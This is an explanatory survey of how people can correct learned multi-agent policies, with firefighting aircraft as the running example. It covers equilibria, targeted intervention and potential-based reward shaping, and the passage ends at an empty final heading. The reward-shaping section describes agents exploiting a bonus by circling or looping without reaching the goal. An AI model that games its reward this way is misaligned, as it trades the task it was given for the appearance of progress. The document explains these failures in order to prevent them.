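# Human intervention in learned multi-agent policies in safety-critical settings

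## What can a person change in a learned multi-agent policy?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as aircraft, robots, vehicles or programs, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does, which is learned in training rather than written by hand. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and the network's weights, often many thousands of adjustable numbers, determine the action for each observation. This makes a learned team hard to correct. An engineer can fix a hand-written controller by finding the line that causes the unwanted behaviour and changing it, but a learned policy has no such line, so a person who wants different behaviour has to intervene somewhere else.

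Firefighting aircraft are a convenient example, and researchers have simulated several versions of the problem. *Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering* (2025) describes a simulation in which two large air tankers fight the Palisades fire of January 2025. They take off from airports outside the town, load water, drop it, refuel and repeat the cycle. A slightly simpler case has three aircraft over a valley where several fires are burning. Every few seconds, each aircraft picks a direction and decides whether to drop water, and the whole team earns a reward when a fire goes out.

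### Returns, games and equilibria

The designers' program issues a numerical reward after each step. The aircraft learn to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ at 0.95, a 10-point reward for a fire that goes out twenty steps from now adds only about 3.6 to the return today. In their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) also interpret γ as the chance that the task continues after each step, so at 0.95 the aircraft learn as if every step had a one-in-twenty chance of being the last.

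The standard model for several aircraft whose actions jointly affect what happens next is the Markov game. It consists of a set of agents, the possible states (where the aircraft and fires are, how much water is left), the actions available to each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward for each agent. At every step, all the agents act at once, the state changes, and each agent receives its reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions, not on earlier ones. Rewards can differ or conflict between agents, but in the firefighting case they are identical. In *Distributed Wildfire Surveillance with Autonomous Aircraft using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), for example, every aircraft earns the reward for each newly observed burning patch, whichever aircraft found it, so that they have no reason to compete for a view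 of the fire front.

Real aircraft also have only a partial view, since smoke or a ridge can hide a fire. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes this problem, where the team shares one reward but each agent acts on its own observations. A good policy then usually needs memory, because a fire the aircraft passed a minute ago may matter more than anything now in its camera's view.

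A solution to a multi-agent problem usually means a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Formally, Uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(π) for every agent i and every alternative policy π′ᵢ, where Uᵢ is agent i's expected return, π is the full set of policies and π₋ᵢ is every policy except agent i's. An equilibrium can still be a poor outcome. Suppose two aircraft must each pick one of two fires. The large fire goes out only if both attack it, and is worth 10. The small fire is worth 3 if one aircraft attacks it and 4 if both do, because it goes out sooner. It is an equilibrium for both to attack the large fire, but it is also an equilibrium for both to attack the small one, because an aircraft that switches alone cuts the team's reward from 4 to 3. The team can therefore settle on 4 when 10 is available, and correcting only one aircraft's policy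 cannot improve the result.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes centralised training with decentralised execution as the dominant approach for cooperative teams. During training, usually in a simulator, a second network (the critic) estimates the expected return from the full state and everyone's actions, and the learning algorithm uses these estimates to improve each policy. In operation, the critic is gone and each aircraft acts on its own observations and any messages the design allows. The whole fleet can instead share one central policy, as in the Palisades model, but this scales badly. If each aircraft has ten possible actions, three aircraft have a thousand joint actions and six have a million. With decentralised execution, a person who wants to intervene during flight has no central controller to correct, only several separate policies that were trained together.

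### Four places to act

Changing the reward is the least direct way to change how the aircraft behave. Designers usually build the reward as a weighted sum. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Exploration in Wildfire Response*, Chandra and Ng (2026) trained drones in simulation with a reward that gives a weight of 1.5 to keeping a good distance from the fire, 1.2 to exploring, and one millionth to energy use. It also includes bonuses for moving and for discovering fires, and a penalty for staying near the edge of the map. A person can change one of these weights or add a term, which researchers call reward shaping. For example, a small penalty for flying close to another aircraft was added to the 2018 surveillance design. People can also supply reward themselves. In *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Arabneydi,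 Islam and colleagues (2025) add a human's reward to the environment's at each learning step.

Changing the reward affects behaviour only through training, because the reward is a signal for the learning algorithm, not an input to the policy. A new reward therefore has no effect on an aircraft already flying with a frozen policy, one whose weights no longer change, until engineers retrain the policy. Restoring the old reward does not by itself restore the old behaviour, so undoing the change also takes retraining unless the engineers kept a copy of the old weights.

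A more direct route is to change the network. Write the policy as π(a | o; θ), the probability of action a given observation o, where θ is the network's weights. Training adjusts θ in a very large number of small steps, whereas a weight edit changes it directly, without a full training run. The edit takes effect as soon as someone loads the edited network onto the aircraft and lasts until someone reloads the old one. An activation edit leaves θ unchanged. It adds to or overwrites some of the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next as the network runs. It can be made during operation, takes effect from the next decision, and ends when the operator switches it off. Both kinds of edit can take effect quickly, but it is hard to know which numbers to change, since nothing in the network labels the weights that keep an aircraft clear of a ridge.

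Some policies, written π(a | o, g; θ), take a goal g as an extra input. The goal might be a sector to patrol, a role such as "scout", or a grouping of aircraft. An operator can change the team's intent during operation by sending a new g. The change takes effect at the next decision after the message arrives, and sending the old goal reverses it. This works only if the policy was built with a goal input, and the policy may respond badly to a goal unlike any it met in training. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists direct commands, demonstrations and language instructions among the ways people steer teams, but notes that such methods typically use the human input as data for training the policy. A command used that way is not an intent change in this sense, because it alters the weights and takes effect only after training.

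Finally, a person can replace the action the policy chose, which is called a takeover. In many studies, a program stands in for the person. Arabneydi and colleagues write this as a switch. In slightly simplified notation, the aircraft executes m·h + (1 − m)·p, where h is the human's action, p is the policy's, and m is 1 when the person is flying and 0 when the policy is. No other change takes effect sooner or is easier to switch off, but switching off a takeover does not undo what happened during it. Water dropped on the wrong slope cannot be recovered, and the policy resumes control from a position it might never have reached by itself. If the policy is still learning, *UniIntervene++* (2026) points out that human interventions also affect where the system collects its data and what it then learns from them.

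Developers choose whether a deployed policy keeps learning. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) describe three options in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*: keep the policy fixed, let it continue learning, or retrain it when the environment changes. If the policy is fixed, operators cannot alter its behavior by changing the reward until it is retrained.

A person can make any of these changes to one agent (a targeted intervention) or to every agent (a global intervention). The choice matters because, after a targeted intervention, the other aircraft still have policies they learned alongside the changed aircraft's old policy.

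### What "stable" means

People who worry that an intervention will make a team unstable may have quite different things in mind.

Learning is stable when returns improve or level off during training, without swinging widely or collapsing. MARL is prone to instability even without human intervention, because each agent's environment includes other agents whose policies are also changing, a problem called non-stationarity. Introducing a new reward halfway through training adds another change for the agents to adapt to. Learning stability is not a concern for frozen policies, since they are no longer being trained.

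Coordination stability depends on how well the agents' policies fit together. Suppose one of three aircraft has always covered the south of the valley, and an operator edits its weights so that it favours the north. It may still fly faultlessly, but the other two continue to leave the south to it, so the south burns. Nash equilibrium is a strict version of this idea. *Markov Potential Game Construction and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an equilibrium as a stable policy profile that no agent has an incentive to leave. In practice, a looser test is whether the agents' behaviours still complement each other after the intervention.

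Dynamic stability is a property of the physical machine, and the concept comes from control theory. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) defines it around a target state, such as level flight at a set altitude. The controller must hold the machine at the target once it arrives, and paths that start near the target must stay near it. To prove this, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy measure that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never rises as the system runs. For an aircraft with altitude error e, the measure could be e². If the controller halves the error at each step, e² falls to a quarter of its previous value and the aircraft settles. If it overcorrects, so that an error of 10 metres becomes one of 12 metres on the other side, e² grows by 44% a step and the aircraft swings more and more widely.

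A high return does not prove that a policy is dynamically stable. Vernade and colleagues point out that control engineers often state their objective as stability or tracking a path, while reinforcement learning maximises reward without prescribing a path. The two aims coincide in some well-understood cases, such as linear systems with quadratic costs, where the optimal expected cost is a Lyapunov function and the best controller is therefore stable. This guarantee does not extend to neural-network policies flying through smoke.

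### Performance in a safety-critical setting

A setting is safety-critical when failure can injure people or cause irreversible damage. Retzlaff and colleagues describe situations where failures harm humans directly, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives autonomous driving, healthcare and robotics as examples. Learning by trial and error involves mistakes that would be unacceptable over a burning town, which is one reason so much of the learning happens in simulators.

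It also means return alone is a poor measure of whether an intervention worked. Researchers also report task success, defined to suit the task. Chandra and Ng count a drone as successful if it flies 300 steps without hitting anything and detects a fire. Researchers count safety violations separately because return can rise even when violations increase. In a hypothetical scoring scheme where a fire earns 100 points and a dangerously close pass loses 10, a policy that puts out one more fire but makes five more close passes scores 50 points higher.

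Kushwaha and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to measure danger separately from reward. The policy maximises its return subject to a limit on expected cost, where the cost adds up unsafe events such as close passes, just as the return adds up rewards. This limit applies only on average, so a limit of 0.1 close passes per flight allows ten on a single flight in a hundred. Stricter limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or a band of permitted altitudes, must hold at every step. Some designs instead cap the probability of ever reaching a failure such as a crash. Limits that hold at every step are considerably harder to learn, so designers often enforce them with a separate safety filter that checks each action and alters it if necessary.

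### In the loop and on the loop

Interventions also differ in what happens when the person does nothing. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI, defines a human in the loop as someone who must give input or authorisation at every stage, and a human on the loop as someone who monitors the system and can intervene but does not control it directly in real time. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes a similar definition of on-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and apply force while an operator can override them.

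With an operator in the loop, an aircraft over a fire waits for approval before dropping water, so if the radio fails, no water falls. With an operator on the loop, the drop goes ahead unless someone stops it, even if the radio fails. Approval therefore protects against wrong actions and supervision against late ones, but supervision works only while the operator is paying attention. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from NATO's air power centre, JAPCC, warns that long uneventful stretches breed complacency.

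Research on learning uses "human in the loop" more loosely. Retzlaff and colleagues apply it to human involvement at any point, from designing the reward to judging whether a policy is ready to deploy, so a system can be human-in-the-loop in their sense even if no one approves its actions in flight. Even in the narrower sense, one team of aircraft can mix the two arrangements. An operator might reasonably be on the loop for steering, because no one can approve corrections that come several times a second, and in the loop for water drops, which are rare enough to wait for approval.

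## Why does correcting one agent affect the whole team?

Two aircraft over the valley repeatedly meet head-on. Each can keep to its own right or left. If both choose the same side, they pass safely and the team gains 10. If they choose different sides, they fly into each other's path and the team loses 100. Both have learned to keep right, so the team gains 10 at every meeting.

An engineer then corrects one aircraft, say to keep it clear of a ridge on its right, so that it goes left with probability p, while the other aircraft's policy stays the same. The expected payoff is now 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p, which falls to zero at p = 1/11 and to −1 at p = 0.1. Changing one decision in ten eliminates the whole benefit of coordination, even though both aircraft still fly competently and left is as good a side as right. With a smaller correction of p = 0.01, the average payoff is 8.9, which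 looks like a modest loss, but one meeting in a hundred still puts the aircraft on a collision course.

The other aircraft could also switch to the left. It would then gain 10 when the corrected aircraft goes left and lose 100 when the corrected aircraft goes right, for an expected payoff of 110p − 100, where p is the probability that the corrected aircraft goes left. Staying on the right has an expected payoff of 10 − 110p, so switching is better only if p is greater than one half.

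| Chance that the corrected aircraft goes left (p) | Payoff if the other stays right | Payoff if the other switches left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −100 |
| 0.1 | −1 | −89 |
| 0.4 | −34 | −56 |
| 0.5 | −45 | −45 |
| 0.6 | −56 | −34 |
| 1 | −100 | 10 |

Between p = 1/11 and p = 1/2, the pair loses on average, yet the unchanged aircraft still cannot do better by changing its policy. "Both right" and "both left" are equally good Nash equilibria, but a gradual move from one to the other passes through policies that are much worse than either.

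The effect of the correction depends on whether the aircraft are still learning. If the second policy is frozen, it keeps right whatever the first one does, and a complete correction (p = 1) brings a penalty of 100 at every meeting. The engineer then has to change both policies together or leave both alone. If both are learning, the effect depends on the size of the correction. At p = 0.4, the second aircraft stays on the right, so the first gets a higher reward by going right and its training gradually undoes the correction. At p = 0.6, the second aircraft does better on the left. Once it has moved there, the first does best by always going left, and both settle into keeping left.

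*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) makes a related distinction between interventions that come before the agents choose their policies and those that come after. The other agents can take an earlier intervention into account, but after a later one they carry on with policies that suited the old situation. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends this to cases where each agent sees only some of the interventions. This could easily happen in a fleet, for instance if engineers retrain three aircraft alongside the corrected one and leave a fourth with its old software.

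### Learning against a moving target

The second aircraft's payoff fell from 10 to −1, although its own policy, the weather and the terrain stayed the same. This effect is called non-stationarity, and Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, write it as Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ at update k) ≠ Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ at update k + 1), where Jᵢ is agent i's expected return. Agent i's policy is the same on both sides, but its return differs because the other agents have updated theirs. Lin and colleagues point out that this invalidates the convergence guarantees of standard single-agent algorithms, which assume an environment with fixed rules.

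*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) calls this the moving target problem and notes that the effect is stronger when agents know less about each other's policies. Human intervention adds to the problem because a correction can change one agent's policy a lot at once, without any signal to the others, whereas policies usually change in small steps during ordinary training.

Simultaneous learning can also keep a team from recovering after a correction. Suppose a correction leaves the first aircraft on the left and the second on the right. Each then chooses its best reply to the other's current choice, so the first moves right and the second moves left, which leaves them on opposite sides again. If both keep replying to the other's last choice, they can swap sides indefinitely and lose 100 every time. Real learning algorithms take smaller and noisier steps, which often breaks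 the symmetry, but each agent is still adapting to behavior that the other is changing.

One remedy is to let only one agent learn at a time. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) freezes one of two partners while the other trains, then swaps their roles every 20,000 steps, or about 85 episodes. The learner faces a fixed partner during each turn, so the problem becomes an ordinary single-agent one. Each turn has to be long enough for the learner to improve, but not so long that the learner adapts too closely to a partner that is about to change. Taking turns would make training slow with a large fleet.

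### Which equilibrium the team ends up in

In the passing game, the threshold is one half because the two sides are interchangeable. Other games have different thresholds, which indicate how much disturbance a good equilibrium can withstand.

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) studies the stag hunt, a standard model of risky cooperation. Two hunters who both go after a stag get 5 each, a hunter who goes after a hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets −5. If the partner joins the stag hunt with probability q, hunting the stag is worth 5q − 5(1 − q), so it is better than hunting the hare only when q is above 0.7. Ganguly and colleagues argue that, below this threshold, ordinary learning always pushes an agent further from cooperation, so the pair does not return to cooperating without help. Their analysis and simulations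 cover simple repeated games between two players, not aircraft or robots.

In the two-fires example, where the large fire pays 10 and the small one 3 or 4, cooperation can survive a much less reliable partner than in the stag hunt. An aircraft should go to the large fire as long as its partner does so with probability above 1/8. If it ends up waiting there alone, the team loses little because its partner is putting out the small fire, whereas a hunter left alone with the stag loses heavily. An intervention that makes one agent somewhat erratic could therefore be tolerable in one team and end cooperation in another, even if the agent's behaviour changes by the same amount in both.

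These thresholds also suggest that a person might be able to shift a whole team by guiding one agent far enough that the others do better by following. *Targeted* intervention tries to use one agent in this way to influence equilibrium selection, the game theory term for which equilibrium a group settles on.

### Drawing who depends on whom

Whether correcting one agent changes what the others do depends on how their decisions are connected. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) introduced a way to draw these connections. A multi-agent influence diagram has ovals for chance events, rectangles for decisions and diamonds for payoffs. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides, and arrows into a payoff show what the payoff depends on.

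The example involves two neighbours. Alice is thinking of building a patio, which would be worth more with a sea view, but Bob's tree is in the way. She can poison the tree. Bob can't see whether she has, but he can see the tree getting sick and can pay for a tree doctor. Alice then decides whether to build, knowing whether the doctor came but not how the tree is doing.

For each pair of decisions, Koller and Milch ask whether an agent needs to know the *rule* behind one to make the other well. To decide whether poisoning is worthwhile, Alice needs to know how Bob responds to a sick tree, so her poisoning decision relies on his doctor decision. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's rule, because he only has to treat the tree in front of him. The relevance graph has a link for each such dependence. Here it has no loops, so the decisions can be worked out one at a time, starting with Bob's doctor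 decision, then Alice's patio decision, then her poisoning decision.

The passing game has a loop because the aircraft move simultaneously and the payoff depends on both choices. Each aircraft needs the other's rule before it can choose its own, so neither decision can be solved first. Agents that learn separately in effect try to solve one decision at a time anyway, which is how they can end up swapping sides.

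Koller and Milch treat all the decisions in a loop as a cluster and solve them jointly, working through the clusters in order. This can greatly reduce computation. In their example, landowners on both sides of a new road each choose what to build, and only the pairs facing each other form loops. With four landowners, a standard method would need a table with about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries. Their algorithm solved a version with 34 landowners in an hour and 21 minutes. Centralised training plays a similar role in MARL, because it adjusts the agents' policies together.

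An agent may depend on another agent's policy even when it can see that agent's actions. In one of Koller and Milch's examples, a card player sees her opponent's bet but not his card. To infer anything about the card, she has to know which cards he bets on. Similarly, if an aircraft used to turn north only when it had spotted fire there, its teammates may have learned to treat the turn as a sign of fire. If an edit makes the aircraft turn north for some other reason, the turn no longer reliably indicates fire, but its teammates will still respond as if it did.

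### Guiding one agent with a pre-policy

*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) uses these diagrams to compare three arrangements. When agents organise themselves, the relevance graph has loops. When a coordinator guides every agent, the loops disappear, and if the agents rely only on the coordinator's signal, no links remain. When a person guides only one agent, the loops also disappear in the diagrams Liu and colleagues draw. The guided agent follows the signal, and the others adapt to that agent.

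They illustrate this with two companies whose robots share a warehouse. Each company can set its robots to save space or to move fast. If both save space, they earn 9 each, and if both choose speed, they earn 5 each. If they differ, the company that saves space earns 3 and the other earns 6. Both matching outcomes are equilibria. If the robots have settled on speed, a company that switches to saving space alone drops from 5 to 3, so neither will switch first. Guidance that makes saving space attractive to company A breaks the deadlock. By the same arithmetic as in the passing game, company B earns more by following once A saves space more than 40% of the time, so the guidance has to continue until A passes that threshold.

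Liu and colleagues implement the guidance as a "pre-policy", a small neural network attached to the chosen agent. It takes in the agent's observation and a score for how well the agent is meeting an added goal, and outputs a short list of numbers. These feed into the part of the agent's network that estimates the value of its actions. The guided agent earns the team's reward for the main task plus a weighted reward for the added goal, while the other agents earn only the team's reward. The method combines a reward change for one agent with an extra input, and the pre-policy and all the agents train together, so it can't redirect a team whose policies are already frozen.

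Formally, the aim is to choose guidance g that maximises

P(u* | do(g)) = Σ P(u* | σ) · P(σ | do(g)),

where u* is the best combined result on both goals, σ is a possible set of strategies for the team, the sum runs over all such sets, and "do" means that someone sets g from outside. The guidance acts on the second factor, the chance that the team ends up with each set of strategies. Suppose that, left alone, the two aircraft are equally likely to settle on left or right, and the operator prefers left. If guiding one of them raises the chance of "both left" from 0.5 to 0.9, the causal effect of the guidance is 0.4.

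Liu and colleagues prove that, under mild mathematical conditions, at least one form of guidance maximises this effect and at least one does no harm. The result is limited because giving no guidance at all counts as doing no harm, and the proof does not show that training will find the best guidance.

The experiments also differ from the diagrams. Koller and Milch's criterion removes the loop only if the guided agent can find its best choice without knowing the others' rules. In the experiments, that agent still earns the shared task reward, which depends on what its teammates do. A strong enough added reward could override this dependence, but the weights were sometimes small (0.6 in one navigation task, and 0.02 or 0.035 in a card game). The loop-free graph is probably better understood as an approximation, and the main argument for the method is how well it performs.

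### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments, with five training runs for each result. They plot the returns but do not tabulate them, so it is easier to see which method did better than to see by how much.

The first environment is a navigation task in the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, where three agents on a flat surface must cover three landmarks without colliding. The added goal was for the guided agent to head for a particular landmark in one version, and for whichever landmark was farthest from its two teammates in another.

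The second is Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players can see everyone's cards but their own, and they have a limited number of hints to help each other play cards in the right order. Experienced players rely on conventions, and a team can settle on many different ones, which makes the game a good test of equilibrium selection. One added goal was the "5 Save" convention. Each colour has only one 5, so a team that loses it can't recover the points. The guided agent lost a point of added reward when a teammate held a 5 that nobody had hinted at and the agent used a hint on something else. Another added goal was "The Chop", a rule about which card to discard.

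Guiding one agent generally did about as well on the main task as guiding all of them, and better on the added goal. Liu and colleagues suggest that it is hard to give several agents goals that don't conflict. In a four-player version of Hanabi, guiding one agent also did better on the main task. However, the comparison covers only one kind of global intervention, in which every agent gets the same kind of module. A global scheme that gave each agent its own role might do better. The appendix also compares the guided agent's score on the added goal with the average score per agent under global guidance.

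In another test that removed the pre-policy and kept the added reward, the guided agent still achieved the added goal, but the team did notably worse on the main task. This suggests that correcting an agent only by rewarding the desired behaviour can harm the team's performance, although some forms of reward shaping provably leave the set of equilibria unchanged.

The relevance graphs imply that guidance should especially help agents that learn separately, and it did. With guidance, separate learners performed as well as a centrally trained team in the navigation task and matched or beat centrally trained agents in Hanabi.

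The size of these gains depends on the baseline. Many MARL systems train a single network and give every agent a copy, which makes coordination easier. Liu and colleagues train a separate network for each agent because the guided agent has to differ from the rest. Their method generally beat other teams with separate networks by a clear margin, but often did only about as well as teams that share one. An engineer who can use a shared network may therefore get a similar score on the main task without guidance, though guidance would still add some control over how the team does the task.

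### Where the method may fail

The first limit is that the added goal must not conflict with the main task. The theory covers a choice among equilibria that are equally good for the main task, such as "both left" and "both right". It doesn't cover cases where an operator wants the aircraft to fight a small fire because it is next to a school, but fighting a larger fire earns more reward. Many safety corrections conflict with the main task in this way, since keeping farther from smoke or other aircraft usually takes longer.

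Second, someone has to know the structure of the diagram in advance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult in realistic environments. With three agents and three landmarks, it is easy to tell whose decisions depend on whose. Over a real fire, these dependencies may change when an aircraft runs out of water or a radio fails. A link missing from the diagram could lead the operator to guide an agent that the others ignore.

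The method is also sensitive to noise that the agents didn't meet in training. Liu and colleagues added noise to the agents' estimates of their hidden cards in Hanabi. When the noise had a scale of 0.2 in both training and testing, the guided team kept most of its advantage. They also tried adding noise only in testing, which is closer to what happens when a system leaves the simulator. Even at a scale of 0.02, the guided team's main-task return was then about level with that of a team sharing one network, and it had no significant advantage on the added goal over unguided agents with separate networks.

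Neither environment is safety-critical, since a collision between dots on a screen only lowers the reward and a bad game of Hanabi harms no one. The added goal also came from a programmed score, so the experiments don't show whether a person could express a useful goal in that form. Liu and colleagues suggest that targeted guidance could suit safety-critical systems because it is applied to only one agent. That is plausible, as there is less to check, but the passing game shows that a change to one agent can still endanger every agent it meets.

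### Choosing which agent to guide

In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues picked the guided agent by hand and kept it fixed. They tested this choice once, in a navigation task with one agent five times as fast as the other two. Guiding one of the slower agents gave modestly better team results than guiding the fast one. They think this is because the two slow agents had the most trouble coordinating with each other, so making one of them more predictable helped most. If that holds more widely, the most capable member of a team isn't necessarily the best one to guide.

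*AgentGrad* (2026) looks for the agent to correct in teams of language models that pass work down a line. It starts with the last agent and works backwards, intervening on each in turn to see whether that resolves the failure. In one comparison, 98% of the agents it selected were late in the line, compared with 89% when it tried agents in random order. Late agents therefore seem to be the usual place for a repair, but the search order also affects which agent is selected. The method requires rerunning a failed task repeatedly, which is possible in a simulator but not during a real fire.

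*On a Closed-Loop Controller for the Coevolutionary Model of Actions and Opinions* (2026) studies a larger-scale problem much like the passing game. The members of a network influence one another, and the network has two stable states of full agreement. The controller chooses which members to target to bring everyone to the preferred state with less effort. The members follow a simple mathematical rule, so the results don't carry over directly to neural-network policies, but the controller can change its targets as the team responds, which Liu and colleagues' fixed choice doesn't allow.

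One agent may not be able to steer the rest. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) considers a player who can't change anyone's rewards and can influence the other learners only through its own play. It uses control theory to derive conditions under which that player can bring the others to a chosen state. Where such conditions fail, the operator needs more than one point of influence. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), for example, a mediator uses recommendations and payments to bring all the players to its preferred equilibrium. This gives the operator more leverage but requires a channel to every agent, which targeted intervention was meant to avoid.

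## When does changing the reward correct behaviour without spoiling it?

Suppose the aircraft over the valley learn slowly because they get no reward until a fire goes out, so an engineer adds a bonus for reaching a point halfway to the fire. The fire is two steps away, putting it out earns 10, entering the halfway point earns 5 each time, and γ is 0.9. Flying straight to the fire earns 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. But an aircraft can also keep turning back to the start and entering the halfway point again. This earns 5 on every second step, for a discounted total of 5 + 5 × 0.9² + 5 × 0.9⁴ + … = 5/(1 − 0.81), or about 26.3, so the best policy under the new reward is to fly back and forth and never put out the fire.

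Learning agents can find loops that earn reward without reaching the goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a bicycle for making progress towards a goal. The agent rode in circles, collecting the reward without ever arriving. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) describes a similar failure in teams of simulated agents that cross a grid to reach a series of targets. The agents earned a small reward for stepping onto each waypoint, and they could fall into stepping back and forth, which earned the reward about half the time.

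### Paying for arrival and charging for departure

The remedy is to take the bonus back when the aircraft leaves. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, suppose the halfway point has a potential of 5, and the start and the fire each have a potential of 0. Entering the halfway point now adds 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 to the reward, and turning back subtracts 5. With the second step discounted, the round trip adds 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. Flying on to the fire gives a total discounted reward of 4.5 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 9, the same as under the original reward.

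| Extra reward | Return from flying to the fire | Return from circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| Bonus of 5 for entering the halfway point | 14 | 26.3 |
| Potential of 5 at the halfway point | 9 | 0 |

The same cancellation happens on any route. Over T steps, the shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate state's potential appears twice in the sum, with a plus sign on arrival and a minus sign on departure, so these terms cancel. If the task goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the designer sets the final potential to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the aircraft started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policies are still the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for a single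 agent in 1999.

The shaping still helps because it changes when the reward arrives. The aircraft gets 4.5 as soon as it reaches the halfway point, long before a random search is likely to put out a fire. The ideal potential would be the state's true value, the return that the best policy earns from there. In the example, this is 9 at the start, 10 at the halfway point and 0 once the fire is out. With these potentials, each step towards the fire earns a total of 0, including the shaping, while turning back earns 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9. The aircraft could then pick the right move by looking only one step ahead. An engineer who knew these values would already have solved the problem, so in practice the potential is an educated guess.

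### Several agents, and potentials that change

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extends the result to Markov games with any number of agents, whose rewards may agree or conflict. Each agent i can have its own potential Φᵢ. Lu and colleagues prove that the shaped game has the same Nash equilibria as the original game.

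Subtracting Φᵢ(s) from both sides of the inequality that defines an equilibrium preserves the inequality, because Φᵢ(s) is the same for every policy agent i could choose. Lu and colleagues show that the resulting values are the ones agent i would have in a game with reward Rᵢ + Fᵢ. The agent's equilibrium value in state s therefore changes from Vᵢ(s) to Vᵢ(s) − Φᵢ(s), and a change of policy that gained it nothing before still gains it nothing. This means an engineer can shape one aircraft's reward and leave the others' alone without adding or removing any equilibria.

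They also prove the converse, that any extra reward without this form changes the equilibrium in some game. Their proof builds a game with three states, where one agent chooses between a direct route to the last state and a detour through the middle one. The bonus of 5 from the opening example fits this construction. If the direct route is worth 2.5 and the detour nothing, the agent should go direct. A bonus of 5 for entering the middle state makes the detour worth 5, so the detour becomes the agent's best choice. A potential of 5 there would add 4.5 when the agent enters and subtract 4.5, after discounting, when it leaves, so the direct route would stay best.

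The converse means only that no other form of bonus is safe in all games; a particular bonus may still be harmless in a particular game. Abboud and Gal, for example, replace the original reward with one that a neural network learns. They prove that this keeps all the equilibria if, with the other agents' policies held fixed, the new reward ranks every pair of possible histories the same way as the old one. The proof also requires an environment without chance events. Their network learns from 16-step snippets, so it can only approximate the ranking condition.

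People rarely guess the potential right the first time, and may want to change it during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that they can, as Bahrpeyma explains, provided the shaping term uses the potential in force at each moment:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Here k counts the steps, so Φₖ₊₁ is the potential when the agent arrives and Φₖ is the potential when it left the previous state. The terms still telescope because the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same one that was added, discounted, when it arrived. Suppose an engineer cuts the halfway potential from 5 to 2 while an aircraft is there. The aircraft received 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for arriving, so the program must still subtract 5 when it leaves. If the program subtracts only 2, the aircraft gains 4.5 − 0.9 × 2 = 2.7 from the visit. An engineer who fades out the guidance by multiplying the whole shaping term by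 a shrinking weight makes the same mistake. Each potential has to be multiplied by the weight for its own step.

Many learning algorithms make this harder by storing old experience and training on it again later. If the program updates the potential at one end of a stored step but not the other, the cancellation fails. If it updates both ends, each training batch is sound on its own, but the agent is solving a series of slightly different problems. Bahrpeyma notes that the theorem doesn't establish how well the agent will learn from them.

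Claims that a method leaves the best policy unchanged also need checking. A 2015 method was meant to turn any advice into potentials that change over time without affecting the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2020 and 2022 that the method can change the best policy, and that fixing this removes much of the benefit. *MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 2015 result in support of its own approach, in which a multimodal model compares the agents' camera images and judges which agent contributes more to the team. However, *MARS-RA* turns these judgements into potentials directly and correctly pairs the potentials for arriving in a state and leaving it, so it doesn't use the 2015 method.

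### What the theorem leaves open

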